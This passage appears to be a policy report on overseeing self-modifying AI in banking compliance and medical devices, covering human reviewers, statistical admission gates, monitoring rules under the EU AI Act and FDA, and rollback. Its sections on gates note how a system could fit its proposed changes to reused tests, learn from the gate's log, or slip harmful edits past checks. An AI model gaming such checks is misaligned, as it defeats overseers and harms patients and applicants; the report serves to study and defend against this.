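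The experiments support the premise that people are unreliable, but not that they are useless. Even when the AI's suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly. MASAI shows that a well-designed combination of people and AI can do better than people alone. Green's argument is weaker against a product like Synapse than against a bank that assigns an analyst to a credit agent and never measures how many errors the analyst catches. Fujifilm tested Synapse and its readers together before the FDA cleared it, which is close to the evidence Green asks for.

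One reply to Green is to give reviewers fewer decisions and prepare them better. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studied human reviewers in consumer credit, found that their judgement matters most in ambiguous cases, so a bank could send them only those cases and automate the rest. Htin suggests having people record their own reasoning before they see the AI's result, and training them in simulations of how the system fails. But if the system selects which cases to send and is confidently wrong about one, the reviewer never sees it.

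Blinded test cases can show whether a reviewer is paying attention. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital could mix cases with known errors into a radiologist's work, as long as they never reached a patient's record. If she caught 14 of 20 in a month, her measured catch rate would be 70%, but with so few cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

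A hospital or bank can also measure override rates, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, but it needs to check them against outcomes. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers approve recommendations without really checking them, or that the system is very good. A higher rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and a reviewer overrides 50 recommendations at random. Her override rate would match the system's error rate, but she would correct only two or three errors and reverse about 47 correct decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that a risk score did not significantly improve a judge's decisions in American bail hearings, and that the judge did not necessarily override the score in the right cases.

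These replies make oversight something an organisation can test. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests show it fails to prevent harm. This answers most of Green's objection for a locked system, but the organisation would have to repeat the tests for a system that changes.

### When the errors move

A good reviewer learns where a system tends to go wrong and concentrates on those cases. Suppose a program reads 100 scans a day and gets five wrong, all among the 20 scans of patients who have had surgery. A radiologist who has learned this skims the other 80 scans and rereads those 20 carefully, catching four of the five errors.

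The program then changes itself and gets only three scans wrong, all among patients who have not had surgery. She rereads the same 20 scans as before, finds no errors, and skims past all three mistakes. The program has become more accurate, but three times as many errors now reach patients.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people work with a simulated AI system and learn when to trust it. An update that made the system more accurate could still make the decisions people made with it worse, if the system began to make errors they had no reason to expect.

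The radiologist no longer has a stable sense of when the program errs, and she may not regain it through experience. She looks carefully only where the old version made errors, so the program now appears to her to have stopped making mistakes. Testing her on the old version's errors would show only that she is still good at catching those.

Before she starts using the new version, the hospital could show her the cases on which it disagrees with the old one. In this example, she would see five scans that only the old version got wrong and three that only the new version gets wrong, and could change her habits that day. She could do this a few times a year, but if the program changed every night, she would need to relearn its weaknesses every morning, unless automatic tests had already rejected most of the changes.

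## Testing each change before it takes effect

An admission gate is an automatic test that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. It can spare people from reviewing most of the changes that a self-modifying system proposes, because software can compare two versions on thousands of old cases. People still have to supply cases with known answers, decide what counts as an improvement and set how many new errors to tolerate. These choices largely determine which versions will run.

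Akhtyamov measured how well such a gate works in his October 2026 simulation of a credit pipeline. Partway through a stream of 23,000 alerts, a regulator reinterprets the rule for flagging applicants. The compliance screen still applies the old interpretation and flags too many people, so the software searches for a change to fix it.

Akhtyamov tried three kinds of reinterpretation, in which the regulator raised the 25% ownership threshold, stopped treating certain kinds of name match as grounds for a flag, or changed how banks must calculate the stake. For example, if an ownership chain starts with a 50% stake followed by a 40% stake, the new calculation multiplies them to give an effective stake of 20%, which is below the threshold. The old screen uses only the first stake, so it flags the applicant.

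The software could adjust the threshold or the list of relevant matches one step at a time. If that kept failing, it could replace the whole ownership check with another from a small library. Both kinds of change had to pass the same gate.

### The rule

The gate compares the screen in use, h, with the proposed version, h′, on stored cases from before the reinterpretation. It starts with the kind of error that prompted the proposal, such as false alarms, and counts three things:

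- n, the number of stored cases in which that error is possible (for false alarms, the cases that the screen should clear);
- b, the number of these that h gets wrong and h′ gets right; and
- c, the number that h gets right and h′ gets wrong.

The reduction in errors, g, and its estimated variance, v, are then:

g = (b − c) / n

v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³

The change passes only if it meets both of these conditions:

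g − 1.96√v > 0

r / |C| ≤ 0.005

C is the set of all stored cases that h gets right, |C| is the number of cases in it, and r is how many of them h′ gets wrong. The left side of the improvement condition is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the reduction in errors, so a small gain that could easily be due to chance will not pass. The other condition allows h′ to get at most 0.5% of the cases in C wrong. It counts errors of every kind, so a change cannot pass by replacing false alarms with a large number of missed flags.

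### A change that removed 287 false alarms

In one run, the software proposed that the screen stop treating a match with the official list of designated persons as a reason to flag. Among 4,561 stored cases that the screen should have cleared, this change removed 287 false alarms and added four. The false alarm rate fell by (287 − 4) / 4,561, or 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 6.9), which easily met the improvement condition.

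The new version failed on regressions. Of the 6,696 stored cases that the existing screen got right, the new version got 864 wrong. That is 12.9%, far above the limit of 0.5%, or 33 cases. In these cases, the new version would have cleared designated owners with stakes above the threshold.

A system that learns from visible mistakes is likely to propose this kind of change. Because analysts review so few clearances, they would see the false alarms disappear but hardly any of the new misses.

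The software failed 21 times to adjust the old check, then four times to replace it. It then proposed calculating the effective stake along the whole chain. This reduced false alarms by 26.3 points and caused 21 regressions, or 0.31% of the previously correct cases, so the gate admitted it.

### Results with and without the gate

Akhtyamov ran the simulation ten times for each of nine reinterpretations. For comparison, he removed the gate and let the software adopt any change that reduced the errors analysts had noticed in the latest 500 alerts. He also tried the gate with stored answers that still followed the old rule.

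| | Gate with updated answers | Gate with old answers | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 8,490 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 0 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on the audit cases | 0 | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 0 | 49 |

In one group of runs without the gate, the regulator had stopped counting bad press as a reason to flag an applicant. The final screens missed an average of 79.7% of the applicants they should have flagged. Their false alarm rate was 2.0%, the same as that of a correctly repaired screen, so a manager who watched only false alarms would have thought the repair had worked. Removing the gate did much less harm when the regulator had only raised the threshold, because the right repair was then to flag fewer people.

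The audit found no harmful changes among the 144 admitted, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Akhtyamov assigned the stored cases alternately to the gate and the audit. Both halves came from the same period and followed the same rule, so, as he acknowledges, a change that passed on one would almost always pass on the other. The 144 changes were also repairs to only nine problems. His test of the final screens on later alerts, which the gate had never used, is more convincing. In all nine groups, the gated screens missed no more flags on average than the correct screen, which missed about 2%.

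The experiment favoured the gate in other ways. Besides using synthetic data and no language model, it found its proposals by randomly searching a fixed list of edits that included the right repair. A language model that wrote its own instructions could propose kinds of harmful change that the experiment never tested. The data also did not record characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, so the gate could not have detected discriminatory changes.

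Akhtyamov also did not simulate human approval. His log has a field for who put each change into use, and in every record it contains the gate's own software account.

He compared the gated software with an engineer who installs the correct repair 2,000 alerts after the rule changes. In the groups with moderate reinterpretations, the software made fewer extra errors in the meantime, for example 82 against 295 after a change of threshold. In the group with the largest change to the stake calculation, it made more, 500 against 408. The 2,000-alert delay is an assumption, and a faster engineer would have done better.

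### When the gate rejects the right change

When the gate tested changes against the old answers, it rejected all of them, including the exact repair on 470 occasions. For example, if the regulator raises the threshold for flagging an applicant's stake from 25% to 40%, an applicant with a 30% stake should now be cleared. But the stored answer for a similar past applicant is still "flag", so the gate counts a correct repair as a new error.

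The gate works only if somebody updates the answers. In Akhtyamov's design, compliance staff write the regulator's new interpretation as a short program and apply it to the stored facts instead of going through the cases by hand. The staff therefore have a great deal of control over the result. If they typed 45% by mistake, the gate would favour screens with the wrong threshold, and the test results would look excellent.

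Updating the answers would often be harder in medicine. The bank can apply a new threshold using only its stored ownership records, but if a new guideline changed which lung nodules a program should mark, radiologists might have to reread the old scans.

The gate rejected the exact repair 25 times even with updated answers, and 24 of those rejections were in the group with the largest change to the stake calculation. Only five of that group's ten runs ended with the correct screen, and the average false alarm rate stayed at 18.1%.

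Random error caused the gate to count some correct repairs as regressions. To imitate mistakes in carrying out the rule, the simulation reverses 2% of the screen's answers, and it reverses the same cases for the old and new versions. When the old version's underlying answer is wrong, the reversal makes it right. If a repair corrects that underlying answer, the same reversal makes the new version's answer wrong, and the gate counts a regression.

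This mattered most for large repairs. In the group with the largest change, the published error rates imply that the correct repair altered the answer in about 21% of cases. Two per cent of those, or roughly 0.42% of all cases in the group, would look like regressions. The old screen was right in only 78% of cases, so the apparent regressions came to about 0.54% of its correct answers, just above the 0.5% limit.

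Raising the limit to 1% let all ten runs recover without admitting any harmful changes. No harmful change had passed at 0.5% either, so the experiment does not show how much protection is lost by raising the limit. Akhtyamov suggests adjusting the limit to the random error expected from each change.

A single limit also treats all regressions as equally bad. In the worked example, the gate would have allowed 33 regressions whether they were unnecessary reviews or missed sanctioned owners. A hospital would probably want a much stricter limit for missed cancers than for false alarms.

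### Why repeated testing misleads

A change with no real effect has about a 2.5% chance of meeting a condition like Akhtyamov's for improvement, since a 95% interval lies entirely above zero by luck about that often. This is a small risk for one change, but it grows with the number of attempts. If all of the roughly 83 changes in one of Akhtyamov's runs were useless and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is:

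1 − 0.975⁸³ ≈ 0.88

On average, about two would pass. The 88% figure illustrates the problem but does not describe Akhtyamov's gate. His software tested similar edits on the same stored cases, so the results were far from independent, and the limit on regressions would have stopped some changes that would otherwise have passed by chance.

Reusing the same test cases creates another problem, because whoever proposes the changes can gradually fit them to the test. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), six researchers, four of whom worked at the FDA, simulated a developer who does this. The developer starts with the best possible model, so every change makes it worse, and tests 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer learns only whether each change passed, and makes further changes in the same direction as any that did.

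With an ordinary test that had a 10% error rate, at least one bad change passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the area under the ROC curve had fallen by an average of 0.025, although the test indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall error rate at 5% over 83 tests, each test could have an error rate of only 0.06%. The correction must be much larger if the developer reacts to the results, because each pass or fail can lead to a different next proposal. Over 15 rounds, the developer might test any of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 changes, and the standard correction divides the error rate among all of them. This makes it very hard for a good change to pass.

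Feng and Pennello's team found less wasteful corrections. When a change passes, their methods reassign its share of the permitted error rate to later tests. The methods also account for the fact that successive versions of a model tend to be similar. In another simulation, the developer retrained a model on new data and mostly proposed real improvements. The standard correction approved an average of two out of a possible 15 changes, and the final model had an area under the curve of 0.75. The best new method approved an average of 5.5, and its final model had an area of 0.80. In the simulation with only bad changes, all the corrected methods kept the chance of approving any of them to 10%.

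These methods reveal only whether a change passed, because detailed scores would make it easier to learn how to pass the test. Akhtyamov's random search could not learn from its rejections, but a language model could do so by reading the gate's log. A bank that gave its agent access to the log would therefore need a stronger correction or a regular supply of new test cases.

### Slow decline through approved changes

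A system can also get worse through a series of changes that each pass a reasonable test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one, and the small losses add up.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same problem in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They considered a new model acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than five percentage points below the comparison model's, and at least one was higher. This seems sensible, since a hospital might accept a few more false alarms to find more disease.

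They then simulated a manufacturer whose models slowly got worse. Each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the manufacturer alternated which measure it lowered. Every change was acceptable by itself, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement.

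| Comparison for each new model | Steady decline: changes approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Mixed changes: changes approved | Mixed changes: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the first model stays in use) | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| The last approved model | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| The first model | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Every earlier approved model | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

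Testing each proposed version against the last approved model let sensitivity fall by more than seven points in the first simulation. Testing against the first model prevented most of that decline but did badly in the second simulation. Once the software had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still pass because it was better than the original. The safest policy was to compare each proposed version with every version approved so far.

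The last policy in the table also limits the error from repeated tests. An approval counts as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved one. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds by giving each test a share of the permitted error and capping the sum of the shares in the window at 0.2. The limit applies to each window, so over 150 rounds it would still allow about two bad approvals.

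Akhtyamov's gate compares each proposal only with the screen in use, so some bio-creep is possible. Suppose ten changes in a row each removed many false alarms but made the screen miss 0.4% of the cases it had previously got right. All ten could pass, and together they would make the screen miss about 4% of those cases. His simulation could not test this well, because no run with the gate admitted more than four changes.

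These policies work best when patients stay similar over time. In a simulation where the better of two models kept changing, the policy of comparing every earlier version produced an average sensitivity of 68.7%, while leaving the first model unchanged produced 71.2%. A change could pass a test on recent patients and then perform worse on the next ones.

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposes software that uses incoming monitoring data to adjust how readily it approves changes. It can also decline to make a prediction, which in a clinic could mean leaving the case to a doctor. The method requires the correct outcome for every monitored patient, and its guarantee holds only if the patient population does not change too much from one period to the next.

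### Certificates that remain valid at any time

An ordinary confidence interval is designed for one look at a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance. If software checks the results after every case and stops as soon as they look good, useless changes will pass more often than the stated error rate. An "anytime-valid" test allows continual checking.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a gate of this kind, designed at JPMorgan Chase. The gate runs the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks, scores each result from 0 to 1, and compares the two versions' scores on each task. It records each decision in a certificate, along with the evidence and how much of the permitted error the test used.

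After n tasks, the average difference has a margin of error of:

(1/n) √{(ρ + nσ²) [2 ln(2/α) + ln((ρ + nσ²)/ρ)]}

α is the permitted error rate, σ measures how much the differences vary, and ρ sets the sample size near which the margin is narrowest. The true average stays within the margin at every n simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, so the software can check the results any number of times without exceeding the permitted error rate.

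This freedom requires more data. With α = 0.05, σ = 1 and ρ = 100, the margin after 1,000 tasks is 0.104, compared with 0.062 for an ordinary 95% interval. To match that precision, the anytime-valid test would need about 2.9 times as many tasks.

The formula takes care of repeated looks at one change. To cover many changes, Sengupta divides a total error budget, δ₀, among the tests. The kth test receives:

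δₖ = δ₀ / [Z k ln²(k + 1)], with Z ≈ 3.39

These shares add up to δ₀ however many tests there are, so nobody has to say in advance how many changes the system will propose. With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets 3.1%, the second gets 0.6% and the 83rd gets about 0.0009%. The margin of error grows slowly as α shrinks, so the 83rd test would need only about two and a half times as many tasks as the first to detect the same improvement.

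The gate also allows for the possibility that a change will alter the tasks the agent receives. If a triage agent starts sending more patients to hospital, for example, the patients who return to the clinic will be different. A change passes if:

L − sW ≥ −t

L is the lower end of the interval for the average gain. W is the distance between the old and new distributions of scores, s is an assumed sensitivity to such shifts, and t is the loss the developers will tolerate. If the average gain is 0.06 with a margin of 0.04, L is 0.02. With W at 0.06 and s at 0.5, the left side is −0.01, and the change fails unless t is at least 0.01. This part of the test is only as good as the choice of s, and Sengupta says that no estimate of s made during use can come with its own guarantee.

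A tolerance above zero also brings back the risk of bio-creep, because the gate compares each change with the current version. The error budget limits how often the gate is wrong about a change, but ten correctly measured losses of 0.01 can still add up to 0.10.

Sengupta's experiments provide little evidence about how well the gate works. He tested a larger set of mechanisms on 52 software problems, running each configuration once. The full set raised the number solved from 29 to 34 with one language model and from 24 to 28 with another. But he had switched off the gate for changes to the harness because each round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for most of the other mechanisms combined.

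When he ran that gate by itself, it accepted no changes, so the run was in effect a repeat of the configuration that had solved 29 problems. This time it solved 36. Chance alone may therefore move the score by seven problems, which makes gains of four and five hard to interpret.

The statistical guarantee is also incomplete. Sengupta takes each part from published work but does not prove that the parts remain valid together when the system proposes its own changes and affects the tasks it receives. He warns that the gate may keep rejecting changes indefinitely.

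His design builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, described in *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). That system also uses an error budget to limit the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. Its developers caution that this chance alone is not enough to judge a gate. A hospital would also need to know how harmful the accepted mistakes could be, how many useful changes get through and how much evidence each test requires. The developers have shown that the method runs in a short demonstration, but not yet that it is useful more widely.

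### What is left for a person to review

Even an imperfect gate can greatly reduce the work of reviewing changes. Akhtyamov's software proposed about 83 changes per run and admitted an average of 1.6. At an assumed 30 minutes per change, a compliance expert would need about 41.5 hours to review every proposal from a run, but only 48 minutes to review the admitted ones.

| What the expert reviews | Changes per run | Time per run |
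|---|---|---|
| Every proposal | 83 | About 41 hours |
| Only the admitted changes | 1.6 | About 48 minutes |

If the bank handled 1,000 alerts a week, a run would last about three and a half weeks. Reviewing every proposal would take nearly a third of the expert's working time, almost all of it spent on changes the gate could have rejected. In less than an hour, she could instead read each admitted change properly and look at some of the cases it affects.

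The reviewer should also see some of the rejected changes. In the runs where the gate kept blocking the correct repair, a reviewer who saw only admitted changes would have had nothing to review while the screen kept raising false alarms. The most useful rejections to review would be those that clearly reduced errors but only just exceeded the limit on regressions. Reviewing one per run would add half an hour. If many changes in a row are rejected and none admitted, she should check whether the stored answers are out of date.

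The expert's most important work comes before the gate runs, when somebody has to write the rule that defines a correct answer, choose the test cases and set the limit on regressions. In Akhtyamov's simulation, people decide what the rule is and the software finds a way to carry it out. An hour spent checking that rule could prevent more harm than an hour spent on any single change, because every later test depends on the rule.

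A person can also look for problems that the gate does not measure. An edit that stopped flagging applicants from one region might pass every test of overall accuracy, but an expert who read it would see the problem immediately. The expert might become less careful if nearly every change she reviewed was sound, so blinded test cases would be useful here too.

### Approving the gate instead of each change

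A bank could go further and remove the expert's review of changes that pass the gate. It might argue that a person still makes the final decision, because she approved the gate and every later result follows from her choices.

This is a reasonable argument for a system as limited as Akhtyamov's screen. The screen has two ways of calculating a stake, five types of name match that it can count or ignore, and thresholds in steps of five percentage points, so there are at most 2 × 2⁵ × 20 = 1,280 possible screens. The bank could test them all on stored cases, and the expert could exclude any she found unacceptable. The gate would then choose only among versions that a person had already judged. Akhtyamov similarly argues that, under the EU AI Act, a provider could describe all the reachable versions and the admission rule in its technical documentation before release, much as a manufacturer does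 in a predetermined change control plan for a medical device.

The argument is much weaker for an agent that writes its own instructions in free text. Those instructions are as hard to approve in advance here as they are in a predetermined change control plan. For example, a clinical agent might stop asking patients with back pain whether they have had cancer. That change could pass if the test cases included no patient for whom the question mattered, even though no doctor had decided that the question was unnecessary.

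The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require a person to authorise each substantial update. Approving the gate does not satisfy a requirement like this, and neither would a log entry naming a software account, though the gate's results would be useful evidence for the person who signs.

For most high-risk systems, there is little reason to skip human review. Once the gate has removed 98% of the proposals, a person can decide on the rest one by one in less than an hour per run. Relying on the gate alone is easier to justify when a change is urgent or the system produces far more admissible changes than Akhtyamov's did.

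Even then, approval of the gate should not be permanent. Feng, Emerson and Simon found that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up many useful changes. They suggest that experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and let an automatic policy approve changes in between. A bank may need to review its gate sooner. If its compliance officer approves a gate in January and the regulator reinterprets the rule in March, the gate will test changes against the wrong answers until someone updates them.

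## Monitoring after approval and reversing a change

A change can pass every test before release and still cause harm, because those tests use past cases. A hospital or bank therefore has to monitor how each new version performs in use and be ready to restore an earlier one.

### Why harm can stay hidden

Monitoring compares a system's decisions with what later turned out to be true. This information often comes too late to be useful, because a self-modifying system has already replaced the version that made the decision.

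Some errors never come to light, because staff rarely look at cases the system has cleared. They can recheck a random sample, though rare errors require large samples. Suppose a program misses a serious problem in one of every 1,000 patients it clears, and a doctor rechecks 200 of them a month. Her chance of finding at least one miss in a given month is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

On average, she would need five months to find the first.

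A system's decisions also shape the data it learns from. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments from its northern branch and 1,000 from its southern branch, and 20 in each group are fraudulent. Its screening system sends investigators a random 90% of the northern payments but only 10% of the southern ones, so they can expect to find 18 frauds in the north and two in the south. A system that learned from these totals would treat the north as nine times riskier and might send even fewer southern payments for checking.

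The bank can correct each group's total by dividing it by the share of that group's payments that investigators checked: 18 / 0.9 = 20 and 2 / 0.1 = 20. This works only if they check some payments from every group.

In medicine, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. If a program predicts sepsis and doctors give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop it. If the program then learns from that patient's record, it might become less likely to warn about similar patients.

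RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* notes that performance also depends on the people using the system. An accurate program can become ineffective if nurses start to ignore its alarms, so a hospital should also monitor what staff do with the program's outputs.

### The EU AI Act's monitoring duties

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Random checks like those in the fraud example could be one such measure, but the Act does not specify how much reduction is enough.

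Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and possible substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. For a self-modifying system, this seems to mean recording every change that could matter and, in practice, which version made each decision.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Six months would be too short to cover a loan that defaults after a year or a cancer that appears after two. Article 12 does not specifically require a tamper-proof log, so a developer should store the log where the system cannot edit it, preferably with each entry containing a digital fingerprint of the previous one.

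Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act. The provider sets out its methods in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Medical device makers and many financial institutions can build these duties into the monitoring they already do under other laws.

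The requirements for logs and feedback loops start with the Act's other high-risk requirements. Until then, Article 72 monitoring has little to check.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In the United States, the most detailed official ideas about monitoring medical AI that changes come from *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the FDA published on 18 August 2026. The FDA says the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to put the ideas into practice.

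The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is what the software does and how independently. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review.

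| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a patient | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

The FDA also recognises that a conversation can begin with general information and become more directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A self-modifying agent could make the same shift over several versions, so the manufacturer would have to reassess the agent's position on both axes.

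Both the FDA and the licensing proposals would test AI before approval in much the way medicine assesses doctors. WSGR, a US law firm, explains that the FDA would assess the finished product, including its instructions and guardrails, not only the underlying language model. The assessment would have two parts.

Benchmarking would use reusable tests and datasets to measure a device's safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability (how well it performs across different patients and conditions). A safety test might check whether the software recognises an emergency. For agents, the FDA would add tests of whether they can plan and carry out several steps safely.

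Clinical confirmation would then test the device in more realistic conditions. A manufacturer could run it on past patients' data, use actors as patients, or have clinicians judge its outputs. In "shadow deployment", the software runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its results. Some devices would need a prospective study, which follows patients from the start, but the FDA does not expect to require one every time.

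After approval, the FDA is considering three ways to monitor a device:

- The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model, using pass marks set in advance.
- Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs.
- The manufacturer could use preset analyses to look for drift in the patients, the data or the model.

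The FDA also asks whether software could do some of this monitoring and, if so, how to test that software. This is especially important for a self-modifying device. If every change triggered new benchmarks, a device that changed nightly would need testing every night, and only software could do that quickly enough. But using the same tests frequently would make it easier for the device to adapt to them. The FDA asks whether outside organisations could keep hidden test sets, which would help limit this.

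The options for handling changes to a medical device after approval range from the manufacturer recording them in its own quality system to the FDA authorising them in advance. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the original assessment could serve as the baseline, and a predetermined change control plan could cover some changes.

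### Can monitoring make up for less evidence before approval?

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch measures one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also points out that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the trade, but its argument about versions is sound, and even stronger for a device that changes itself.

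Lenz is more sceptical. FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks has suggested a similar trade before, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. A more basic problem, in her view, is that the FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should define the requirements they would use to set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary.

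The trade also moves some of the risk to patients. Suppose the program that misses a serious problem in one of every 1,000 patients clears 20,000 patients a month. It would miss 20 problems a month, or about 100 by the time the doctor could expect to find one. A study of 3,000 similar patients before launch would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one miss, without exposing anyone to the program's errors.

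If the program changed itself every month, however, both kinds of evidence would be weaker, because that study would soon describe an old version and the doctor would have only 200 rechecks for each new one. The tradeoff makes most sense when errors are easy to reverse, outcomes are known quickly and the system changes slowly. It would be hard to justify for software that starts stroke treatment by itself.

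The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing devices on them. It warns that if requirements jump sharply at a boundary, manufacturers may design products around the boundary rather than the risk. It also objects to the term "competency", which could suggest that software has general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks.

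Clinicians and hospitals are concerned about who would do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. In an earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to require manufacturers to monitor their tools, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on risk, according to MedTech Dive.

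This division is reasonable for testing the software, since few clinics could benchmark a language model. But the manufacturer cannot see a patient's later diagnosis unless the hospital shares it, so monitoring needs both the manufacturer and the hospital. An FDA advisory committee suggested in 2024 that monitoring could include regular reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, according to RAPS. Such a database could reveal a rare error that each hospital had seen only once.

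Comments on the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices closed on 19 October 2026, and the agency does not seem to have published draft guidance by mid-November. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that FDA officials discussed the subject with UK regulators at a conference in Boston. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's earlier work on AI devices also began with a discussion paper in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

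A Senate discussion draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The committee behind the draft says this would bring better versions to patients. The draft is open for comment until 1 December. Rolling review could shorten the wait for an update, but the FDA's staff would probably be unable to examine every new version if every device changed nightly.

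### When a supplier changes the model

The supplier of a hosted language model can replace the model without any change to the clinic's own software. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible approaches.

The simplest control is version pinning, in which the product always requests one specific version of the model. This prevents ordinary updates from reaching patients unannounced, but it works only while the supplier keeps that version available. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) advises investors to ask whether a supplier can discontinue a model or restrict its use in healthcare, and whether the company has a workable fallback.

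A contract can also require notice before an update or withdrawal. Ninety days' notice would be too short for a change that needs a new FDA submission, because the device maker must finish testing before the FDA's 90-day period begins.

Software can detect a change the supplier has not announced by sending the model the same questions every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Suppose a model usually answers 475 of 500 questions correctly, and its score varies by about five from night to night. A score of 450 would be an obvious warning, but a fall to 470 could be chance. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether nightly tests would be enough to catch an unexpected change by a cloud supplier.

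The developer of a self-modifying product should run the same probe questions on the complete product and on the supplier's model alone, with fixed instructions. If both sets of answers change, the supplier's model is the likely cause. If only the product's answers change, the developer should check the instructions, memory and tools around the model. The questions will still miss problems in areas they do not cover.

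The FDA's proposed master file would let a model's supplier give the agency's reviewers confidential details about the model. Device makers could refer to these details with the supplier's permission. Innolitics lists the possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. One file could support many devices, but it would not authorise the model for any particular use.

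A master file would describe the model at the time of writing, so the supplier's commitment to announce updates would be the most useful part for monitoring. Participation may be low. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Hospitals and device makers could create an incentive by preferring suppliers that submit master files.

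### How to restore an earlier version

Suppose a clinic's triage agent writes itself a rule on 1 March to stop recommending heart tests for patients under 40 with chest pain. Staff discover the rule on 22 March. A rollback would involve these steps:

1. **Stop the agent.** Staff switch to a fallback and block any further changes.
2. **Find the last sound version.** The log shows when the rule took effect, so staff choose the version from 28 February and check that it did not already contain the problem.
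3. **Restore every part.** This means the agent's whole operational logic, including its memory and the supplier's version of the language model. If staff deleted only the rule, notes from the past three weeks might lead the agent to write it again.
4. **Test the restored version on current cases.** The old version may not know about a drug the clinic started using on 10 March.
5. **Approve its release.** A named person reviews the results and decides whether the clinic can use it.
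6. **Find the affected patients.** Staff use the log to identify younger patients with chest pain whom the agent assessed under the rule, and a clinician reviews their cases.

Restoring the memory from 28 February also deletes anything useful the agent has learned since. If a patient reported a penicillin allergy on 5 March, the agent's note of it would be lost. The clinic can avoid this by storing facts about patients separately from the agent's lessons about treatment.

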